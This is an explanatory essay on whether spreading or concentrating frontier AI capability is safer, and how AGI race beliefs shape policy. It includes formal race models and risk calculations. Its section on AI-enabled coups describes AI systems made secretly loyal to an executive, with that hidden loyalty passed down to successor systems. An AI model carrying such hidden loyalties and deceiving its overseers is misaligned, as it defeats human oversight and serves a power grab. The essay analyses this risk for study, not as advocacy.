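# AI capability diffusion, frontier concentration and the AGI race: which is safer, and how race beliefs shape national strategy

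## What capability diffusion, frontier concentration and the AGI race mean

Capability diffusion occurs when more actors become able to build or run artificial intelligence (AI) models of a given capability. Frontier concentration means that few firms or states can build or use the most capable models. The AGI race is the contest, partly real and partly supposed, to be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which commonly means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Researchers and officials disagree about whether the world is safer when many actors hold advanced AI or when a few developers and states do. They also disagree about how governments should act on the belief that a rival may reach AGI first. That belief already affects what states spend, permit and forbid.

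### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Where the frontier begins is a matter of judgement. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a statement that eighteen specialists signed after a Carnegie Endowment meeting, calls the boundary "a fuzzy and contentious line".

Training an AI model produces its weights, or parameters, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training requires compute (hardware and processing), data, skilled staff and a great deal of money. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) put the cost of compute for OpenAI's GPT-3 at no less than $4.6 million in 2020 and cite a report of up to $100 million for GPT-4 three years later. According to The Free Press Journal's *'AGI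 Has Arrived'*, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang claimed in a social media post that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026, used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems. This figure comes from a supplier and is unaudited.

Money alone is not enough, because spreading one training run across a very large cluster without leaving chips idle is difficult engineering, and the people who can do it tend to work for the developers that already lead. A shortage of data had not yet held back general-purpose models when Pilz and colleagues wrote, though they cited a forecast that developers could exhaust high-quality text by 2026.

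### How capability leaves its developer

Falling cost is the slowest channel and the hardest to close. Pilz and colleagues describe it with the formula *p = f_a(f_h(i))*. An investment of *i* dollars buys *f_h(i)* computing operations, which the training algorithms available at the time, *f_a*, turn into performance, *p*. As chips and algorithms improve, the same performance costs less (the access effect) and the same money buys higher performance (the performance effect).

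Some arithmetic shows why the second effect matters. In the figures that Pilz and colleagues collect, computing power per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute for a fixed accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Multiply the two, and the cost of a fixed result falls about thirteenfold in two years and 160-fold in four. The recorded fall for one image classifier, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, is roughly of that size. Now take a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget. At these rates the follower matches the leader's present model in about 22 months, but the leader's own budget has gained just as much in the meantime, so the follower is still 22 months behind. Cheaper training on its own therefore spreads a given capability without shortening the lead. (The rates come from image recognition before 2023 and may be well off for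 today's language models. The logic does not depend on them.)

Followers catch up, however, where performance has a ceiling, because the leader cannot improve much further. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example. But leaders have also lengthened their lead by raising their spending faster than anyone else and keeping their best methods to themselves.

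Publishing a model's weights spreads capabilities much faster. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and offers use of the model only through its own service. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, avoid the term "open source" for most open-weight releases because developers usually withhold the training data or the full code, which others would need to rebuild the model from scratch. They stress that a release cannot be undone. Copies circulate indefinitely, and users can remove the built-in safeguards at little cost by fine-tuning (further training on new data). Licences offer weak protection. The Chinese military allegedly used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it. Developers also have intermediate options, such as staged release, in which they restrict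 access at first and widen it gradually, and structured access, in which they give outsiders enough access for a specific purpose.

A developer that sells access to its model keeps control, since it can monitor how customers use the model and cut them off. But any answer the model gives could be used to train another model. This is called distillation, and it cheaply transfers part of the stronger model's capability. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a reposted essay on American strategy, lists distillation, espionage, leaked weights and clever training on older hardware as ways for a follower to catch up.

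Published research used to spread a good deal of knowledge about how to build AI systems, and now it spreads less. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues conclude that new methods now spread mainly through employees who change companies, and also through leaks and independent rediscovery. They expect competitors, states and perhaps major terrorist groups to be interested in theft. A thief who copies a model's weights gets what a public release would have given everyone, and the developer may not know.

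### Building, using and adopting

Writers cause much confusion by using "diffusion" for at least three things: the spread of the ability to build a model of a given capability, the spread of access to models that others have built, and the uptake of a technology in the ordinary work of firms, hospitals and ministries, which is better called adoption. A bank that pays for OpenAI's service has access to a frontier model but cannot build one. Someone who downloads open weights can run the model and retrain it for new purposes, but could not have built it and cannot build its successor.

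Access also does not always lead to adoption. Bateman and colleagues point out that a download is of little use to people who lack cloud infrastructure, technical training or the right language. In early 2025, China's DeepSeek published a model that came close to the best American ones, and press reports soon described it as widely used in Chinese hospitals and local government. According to Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language summary of an essay in that journal, analysts found some months later that the uptake was shallow. Many institutions ran the model on stand-alone machines, and small hospitals had no information systems that could feed it patient data. The essay argues that the United States is ahead in adoption, contrary to the usual view. Whether or not that is right, people who praise diffusion for its effect on growth are mostly talking about adoption, while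 people who fear it are mostly talking about access and the ability to build, so both can be correct.

Concentration needs a similar distinction, between firms and states. Bateman and colleagues observed in 2024 that a fairly small number of for-profit companies, most of them Western, had made most of the release decisions for highly capable models. This is concentration among firms, though not monopoly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all train large models in the United States and compete with one another, so a country can lead the world while its own developers still race each other. A policy can also affect one kind of concentration without affecting the other. US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are meant to concentrate capability among states, but they do not reduce the number of American developers. Merging the American laboratories into one national project would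 increase concentration among firms but not among states.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

AGI has no agreed test. OpenAI's Charter defines it in terms of the labour market, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they measure with ten groups of tests from human psychology, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, and neither earned any points for long-term memory storage. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, looks at how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026)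 rejects human ability as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not general either.

These definitions can give different answers about the same system. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He checked it against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed under one family, failed under three and was undecidable under the economic one. He did all the scoring himself, so the result is more an illustration than a finding. The launch of OpenAI's Astra soon provided a real example. Huang declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date AGI's arrival to Astra, but the company's launch materials made no formal claim. On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark,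 Astra scored 99.9% when it could retain its own reasoning between moves and 62.7% under the standard test. The organisers said that even the higher score did not prove AGI.

The vagueness of the term AGI affects policy advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes crisis exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants' advice to the US government depended on how much time they thought it had. Their views on timing depended in turn on how each of them defined AGI. Participants who saw a first-mover advantage in AGI wanted a more aggressive response.

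Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human across nearly all cognitive tasks, but American politicians have recently used the word more broadly. Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* notes that the new label covers the same systems as the existing legal definition, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by humans. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that President Trump told a summit in November 2026 that the United States leads the world in superintelligence; he was using this official vocabulary. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* applies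 the term to AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which most people would call AGI.

A decisive strategic advantage is a technological superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all others. A state could in principle have AGI without having this advantage.

### The race framing, and what a lead is for

In its simplest form, the race framing holds that AGI is within reach, that the first state to build it will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage over its rivals, and that a rival is trying to build it, so one's own state must build it first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes this expectation in almost these terms to warn that an all-out race based on it would endanger the United States.

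Every premise is disputable, especially the second. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from a Washington think tank, concludes that AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance, because the state would still need to turn it into wealth, military power or influence at a tolerable cost. An essay in The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, argues that there is no single threshold to cross. According to the essay on the Kritik Bakis site, a narrow lead could be decisive if progress continues to superintelligence, but if AI stays uneven and bounded, a country gains more from adoption than from enormous bets on the frontier. A government that believes the premises will budget and legislate accordingly, even if they are false.

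The arguments about racing and diffusion both involve the idea of a lead, the time by which one actor's best model is ahead of another's. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first, according to the summary in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. A developer that is a year ahead can spend some months on testing and still be ahead, unlike one with a close rival. Pilz and colleagues add that a lead can also help with defence. Large developers will usually discover a dangerous capability first, and how well society can prepare depends on how long the capability then takes to reach careless or hostile actors. For example, a leading model might find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The extra time may help less in biology, where they suspect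 that attack is easier than defence.

If this is right, supporters of diffusion need to address the fact that it can leave whoever is ahead with less time to be careful. Published weights, distillation and theft all shorten the lead in a way that cheaper training by itself does not. The lead is already fairly short. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

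The lead Buchanan describes is between countries, but the decision to slow down for testing falls first to a company. Suppose an American developer is twelve months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival and one month ahead of its nearest American one. It can delay for one month as a precaution before its American rival catches up, unless the American firms agree to wait for each other or their government makes them. Whoever holds a lead may also use it to get further ahead instead of testing, as the race framing implies they should.

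### The kinds of evidence

Nobody has observed a state winning a race to AGI, or an AI system that powerful spreading to everyone, so all the evidence on these questions is indirect. It makes sense to start with arguments, which establish what we would need to know, and then turn to formal models, which make assumptions explicit. These models are only as good as their assumptions. Pilz and colleagues, for example, first assume constant budgets and equal access to new methods, then relax both assumptions because neither holds in practice.

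Measurements of costs and leads describe the recent past and rely on benchmarks that may soon be too easy for models. Experiments can isolate marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what attackers could already do with other tools, but only for existing models and for tasks that researchers can safely set. Observed cases are more realistic but harder to interpret. In 2024, Bateman and colleagues said tentatively that they knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had released an open model it clearly should not have. A year later, Özcan and colleagues warned against equating the absence of catastrophe with safety.

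Some historical races ran to completion, but they involved other technologies. Policy records are good evidence of what governments did but much weaker evidence of why, since officials have reasons to invoke a rival whether or not they fear one. Simulation games and opinion surveys rank last because they record what people expect, and the participants often hold the beliefs whose influence is in question. Even excellent evidence of every kind would not settle every question. Bateman and colleagues class release decisions as value judgements because these decisions depend on how much risk and uncertainty the person deciding will accept.

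## The arguments for spreading AI capability and for keeping it in few hands

### The open letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the company said rivalled the best of OpenAI and Anthropic. Policymakers in Washington then raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI, according to Shepard (2026) in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. On 24 July, a week after the model was unveiled, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared, an open letter that Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and others also signed. The letter had 25 signatories that day, according to Constantin (2026) in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, and more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft.

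Most of the letter is about economics. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an open-weight model without training their own or paying frontier prices, customers avoid dependence on one supplier, and competition lowers costs. On safety, the signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that closed models are not safe by default, since intruders can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If society relies on a handful of closed models, a breach or fault in one harms everyone who depends on it.

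The signatories also appeal to the history of open-source software, where public code has sometimes proved more secure than secret code. The comparison is only partly sound, because a programmer who finds a flaw in public code can usually see its cause and write a fix for every user to install. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and a developer who learns that its safeguards are weak cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded. Still, outside researchers can learn more from the weights than from a paid service, because they can examine how the model works internally and run tests that the developer might not allow.

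Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. He wrote that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to gain permanent military superiority or carry out severe repression. Open weights hardly matter to this fear, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

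He also fears cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems, meaning models that behave in ways their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models could be riskier than closed ones in these respects. But he thinks banning American businesses from using them would achieve nothing, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead calls for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

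Both sides oppose a ban, and both accept that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. Both also call for targeted measures on distillation, but they probably disagree about it more than this suggests. The signatories defend the technique as a normal part of research, which Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found surprising. Amodei stresses that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier.

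The most important disagreement for safety is whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. He worries that a capable model might soon help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. Neither side offers measurements. Amodei wants tests before release to settle the matter, but such tests can only measure what a model adds to an attacker's abilities. They are little help in judging how quickly a country can make and distribute a vaccine.

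Both sides have money at stake. Shepard points out that open-weight models could increase AI adoption and therefore sales of Nvidia's chips, and that closed developers sell access to recover the large cost of building their models. Constantin observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three most prominent companies that had not signed on the first day, would gain most from a crackdown. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. Anthropic did not, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused it of using safety to defend its business. Amodei conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but denied that this was ever his goal.

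Each side's policy proposals also suit its interests. Limits on distillation would protect Anthropic's revenue, and the letter does not mention export controls on chips, which lose Nvidia customers. OpenAI and Google could sign without giving up much, since the letter commits no signatory to releasing a model. None of this shows that either side is wrong, and researchers who sell neither chips nor subscriptions had already made both cases more carefully.

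### The case for few hands

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his scenario, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not remove glass and batteries from the world, nor could they keep the method secret for long, because other scientists would rediscover it. Eventually some people would use it out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for extortion.

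Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population or something comparably bad. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

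The argument applies to AI if a model can give ordinary users the abilities of a specialist in, for example, virology. The danger then grows with the number of users. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. To simplify, suppose that each of the *N* actors with access has a one-in-a-million chance, *p*, of causing a catastrophe in any given year, independently of the others. The yearly probability of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

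| Actors with access | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe | The same if defences stop 99% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0005% | 0.000005% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

The risk looks tolerable with a thousand actors but not with a million, although each actor is no more dangerous. Even with a thousand, a 0.1% annual risk adds up to about 5% over fifty years.

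These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, including that all users are equally capable. If only a thousand of the million users have the skill, materials and patience to carry out an attack, and the rest have no chance of doing so, the yearly risk falls back to 0.1%. But a thousand well-equipped groups, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance, would produce a risk of 9.5%. Who has access can therefore matter more than how many do. This is reassuring only as long as the differences in skill persist, and the fear is that AI will reduce them.

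The assumption that actors behave independently is also doubtful. Bostrom notes that after one such attack the idea would be widely known and others would imitate it. Suppose that nobody tries in nine years out of ten, and that in the tenth each actor's chance is ten in a million. Each actor's average chance is still one in a million a year, but with a million actors the chance of a catastrophe in a randomly chosen year drops from 63% to about 10%. However, society should expect about ten attacks in the bad year, which could overwhelm defences that would cope with one.

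Defence changes the result most. To make a million actors as safe as a thousand undefended ones, defences would need to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts. Banks and email providers may come close to this for some kinds of fraud, where they lose little from each failure and can learn from it. Nobody has shown that defences this strong are possible against engineered pandemics. Reducing the number of people who want to cause harm is less promising. In the simple model, halving every actor's chance lowers the 63% to 39%. Bostrom expects that halving the number of such people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance how destructive the technology will be, and if one person can do the damage, having half as many willing people hardly helps.

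It is less clear that Bostrom's argument supports keeping AI in few hands. He suggests that a small number of closely monitored providers could offer DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anyone buy the machine, which is much like offering a closed model instead of publishing its weights. But he regards suppressing information as at best a stopgap. His general remedy is global governance combined with more intensive preventive policing than any society has known. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, and estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or under 1% of world output. Anyone who accepts the argument for restricting models has to ask how much of this remedy they would also accept once the same capability runs on an ordinary computer.

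Bostrom also describes a danger that remains when only a few actors hold a technology. Even a handful of nuclear states are a worry if ordinary motives, such as fear of being struck first, push each of them towards launching a first strike. They would be little worry if only one in a million of those able to launch would want to. Restricting access therefore protects against rare malice but may leave the rivalry between the remaining holders as dangerous as before. Bostrom admits that a world government would also be a single point of failure, since a pernicious ideology or interest group that captured it might never allow alternatives.

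### The case against a single controller

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how such a capture might happen inside one country. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can stop a coup by refusing to take part. AI systems that outperform top human experts could replace these people, and the paper identifies three ways this would help a small group seize power. A head of state could deploy AI systems loyal only to himself, most dangerously in the army. The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to him, and each generation would pass that loyalty on to the next one it designs, until the military was using disloyal systems. Or a few executives or officials could keep for themselves the AI systems with the strongest abilities in hacking, weapons design and strategy.

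They expect AI development to become more concentrated because training costs are rising, governments may merge projects for security, and a developer that automates its own research might pull far ahead. But they acknowledge that followers may find it easier to catch up, and that a dataset of the most expensive models includes only four groups for 2000 to 2020 but more than twenty since. Access to the best models could also narrow within a company, even if the number of companies doesn't fall. Many employees need that access today to do their work, but if AI systems take over the research, only a few leaders may still need it.

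A single national project would worsen the danger. With no rival of similar ability, nobody outside the project could competently check its models for secret loyalties, and it would have less commercial reason to share those models. The government and the army would also depend on one supplier, so one hidden loyalty or security flaw would affect every system they use. This argument is stronger than the open letter's argument about single points of failure because here the failure may be intentional.

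A calculation shows what independent controllers can add. Suppose that one controller of a very powerful AI system has a 5% chance of abusing it to seize power. Now divide control among five, each with the same 5% chance, and require three of them to agree before anyone can use the dangerous capability. If they decide independently, the probability that at least three are willing is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

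This is about one fortieth of the original risk. The 5% is invented, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup.

The improvement comes entirely from the rule that three must agree. If each of the five has its own system and could seize power alone, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, much higher than with a single controller. Separate projects therefore protect against a coup only if they can stop one another. That may be difficult, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces could not intervene.

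Independence can also fail in less obvious ways. If one percentage point of each controller's 5% risk comes from a shared cause that corrupts all five together, the combined risk rises to about 1.1%, nine times the figure for full independence. Davidson and colleagues describe several such causes. Systems that look different may all derive from one secretly loyal model, a leading developer might sabotage its rivals' training runs, and a war could make every overseer less careful at once. A large lead has a similar effect, because a controller who cannot understand the leader's models cannot make an informed decision about them.

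Open weights do not automatically provide independence either. A thousand organisations that adapt the same downloaded model may all share one hidden flaw. They can inspect the model more freely than customers of a closed service can, which improves the odds of finding the flaw. Still, the open letter counts suppliers and users when it should also count separately built models.

Davidson and colleagues would share skill in political strategy widely, but give hacking abilities first to people who secure critical systems, and military abilities only to several government bodies that check each other. Employees and independent auditors would have access to the models that do AI research. This would spread control among perhaps dozens of institutions rather than give it to anyone with a computer.

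The two calculations conflict less than the public dispute suggests. Going from one controller to five, with agreement required, cuts the risk of a coup from 5% to 0.12% in one example and raises the yearly risk of a rogue attack from 0.0001% to 0.0005% in the other. Going from a thousand actors to a million multiplies the risk of attack by more than 600 but probably adds little protection against a coup. On these numbers, a moderate number of holders who watch one another is safer than either extreme. However, the calculations omit the important risk that several developers may race each other and neglect safety.

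Supporters of a single project base their case on that drawback. Davidson and colleagues grant that centralisation could weaken the race, free up money for safety work and make weights harder to steal. They recommend avoiding it unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, which does not settle the main question for anyone who believes it is necessary. Their scenarios also require AI well beyond the systems of early 2025. A determined leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose, but this objection applies at least as strongly to a central project, where there would be fewer people to resist.

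### Preparing for capabilities to spread

Many writers look for conditions under which society could live with wider access to AI, rather than choosing between publishing everything and locking everything up. One condition concerns the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defending. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use simple models of invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws. In these models, as both sides invest more, the balance favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

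An example simpler than their models shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently and with equal effort. The attacker can exploit any flaw that he finds and the defender misses. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker has nine usable ones on average (100 × 0.1 × 0.9). At 50% he has 25, at 90% he has nine again, and at 99% he has about one. Cheap, capable AI helps both sides find more flaws, so its spread could make software less secure for some years and more secure after that.

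Nobody knows where the turning point lies or how much damage attackers could do before defenders reach it. One flaw may be enough for an attack, and even in the 99% case, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. The defenders are often small hospitals or water companies that search less thoroughly than attackers and install patches late. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument is most useful for AI that scales up existing kinds of attack. It is less reassuring about new kinds, and about attacks on the human body, which can't be patched like software.

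Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) focuses on the time before a dangerous capability spreads. Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that terrorists might one day use AI for catastrophic attacks. But she thinks trying to keep a fixed level of capability from them indefinitely is futile, because the cost of reproducing any given level falls so quickly. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, so inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large garden. Controls on the frontier are more realistic because frontier training still requires enormous clusters of chips that are difficult to hide.

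Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes generally available. She argues that governments and firms should use this time to make attacks less harmful. For cybersecurity, she suggests helping operators of power grids and other infrastructure to improve their practices, building defensive tools with the best models and planning for recovery. For biosecurity, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring disease. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. She judged that the buffer for models that help novices to make known pathogens had already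 begun by 2025.

The buffer may not be long enough. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-weight models lag the frontier by less than two years, whereas Amodei expects defence against a new virus to take several. If both are right, a country that starts preparing only when the frontier model appears will be late. Toner acknowledges that her strategy may fail if AI advances very fast or if a new technique suddenly strengthens models that are already public. She also leaves out the danger of AI systems escaping human control. She argues that preparing helps more than trying to restrict access, which seems right for capabilities that are bound to spread. Delays of a few months could still help, and she supports them.

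*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that restricting diffusion becomes less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows, and that it also blocks beneficial uses. The paper defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. In the earlier calculation, restriction lowers *N*, the number of actors, while adaptation lowers *p*, each actor's chance of success.

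Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more selective approach, "defensive acceleration", in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). Inventors and funders would speed up technologies that protect people without requiring a powerful central authority, such as better ventilation against airborne disease, secure software and tools for checking information. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development also recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, but Buterin worries more about whoever would do the slowing. If it works, his approach would avoid both putting dangerous capabilities in many hands and giving one party control.

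General-purpose AI is hard to classify as defensive or offensive. A model that finds a flaw for a defender to fix can find the same flaw for an attacker to exploit, and a better understanding of viruses helps people make both vaccines and weapons. Better defences also don't delay attacks by themselves. Bostrom warns that differential development cannot solve cases where protection is much harder to invent than destruction. Ventilation and secure software are probably worth funding however the debate about open weights ends, so the case for them gives a laboratory little help in deciding whether to publish a particular model.

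The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that a model can be made safe in itself, because it often lacks the context to determine what its output is for. A persuasive email may be marketing or fraud, so email filters and alert recipients are better placed than the model to stop the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that nonproliferation would make society brittle by leaving it dependent on a few developers. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, warns of the effort involved, noting that nuclear nonproliferation has required inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was enforceable to some extent because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

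Advanced chips are arguably such a bottleneck for training frontier models, though not for running a model after its release. The more serious problem is that resilience usually develops through failure. Banks, for example, learned to detect card fraud after experiencing a lot of it. Society could not learn this way from Bostrom's example of a pathogen that kills billions after a single release. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is therefore most convincing for frequent, limited harms. For the worst harms, it depends on their doubt that AI will soon make such attacks easy. Experiments on misuse bear directly on this doubt.

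Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which predates his work on vulnerable worlds, distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected greater openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. In the longer term, he still thought openness about safety techniques and goals looked good, but openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could intensify competition so much that a developer who paused for safety would lose. On this view, a laboratory could publish its methods for testing models but withhold the weights.

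These kinds of openness are difficult to separate in practice. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety work, but anyone who copies the method also gets a more useful model. Bostrom's concern conflicts most with that of Davidson and colleagues over openness about capabilities. They want developers to reveal how strong their internal models are, so that legislators, auditors and employees can notice a dangerous concentration of power. But a rival that reads the same disclosure learns how far behind it is. Davidson and colleagues would give the most sensitive details only to trusted bodies, which reduces the problem as long as those bodies are competent, independent and able to keep a secret.

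## Formal models of a technology race

A developer that fears losing to a rival may take less care than one with no rivals. Economists and political scientists study this pressure with race models, in which each competitor decides how careful to be, and being more careful slows it down. Researchers can use these models to work out which circumstances would make competitors careless, but not to determine how dangerous AI is.

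### How a lead pays for safety

Much of the later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

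A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can let it win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the runner-up. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which is worth almost *s* − *D*. Overtaking does not pay as long as

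*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses safety of *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is above 1. More safety would let the runner-up overtake it, and less would raise the risk of disaster in a race it was already winning.

| Lead, *D* | Enmity, *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
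| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

In the first row, losing is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the runner-up. Overtaking would be worth less, because it would require safety below 0.2. Doubling the enmity makes losing worthless and halves the safety that the leader can maintain without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

The lead in this model is relative to the delay that precautions cause. If complete safety would delay a project by 20 months, a four-month lead corresponds roughly to *D* = 0.2. If the precautions took only two months, the same lead would leave enough time for complete safety. Faster safety measures can therefore do as much good as a longer lead.

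More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the top two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). At *e* = 1 the leader's safety equals this gap, so expected safety falls from 1/3 with two teams to 1/6 with five, and the chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. Lowering enmity to *e* = 0.5 reduces the risk, but under the paper's formula the chance of disaster still rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five.

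Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them. They also favour steering research towards methods that depend more on skill than on risk-taking, because when skill hardly matters, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions.

### What the competitors know about each other

The paper's best-known claim is that information makes the race more dangerous. Its formulas support a more qualified version. They give these chances of disaster for two teams:

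| Range of capabilities and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind gains little, on average, from cutting corners. But real developers know something about their own abilities, so it is more relevant to compare the last two columns, and which of those two cases is better depends on the circumstances.

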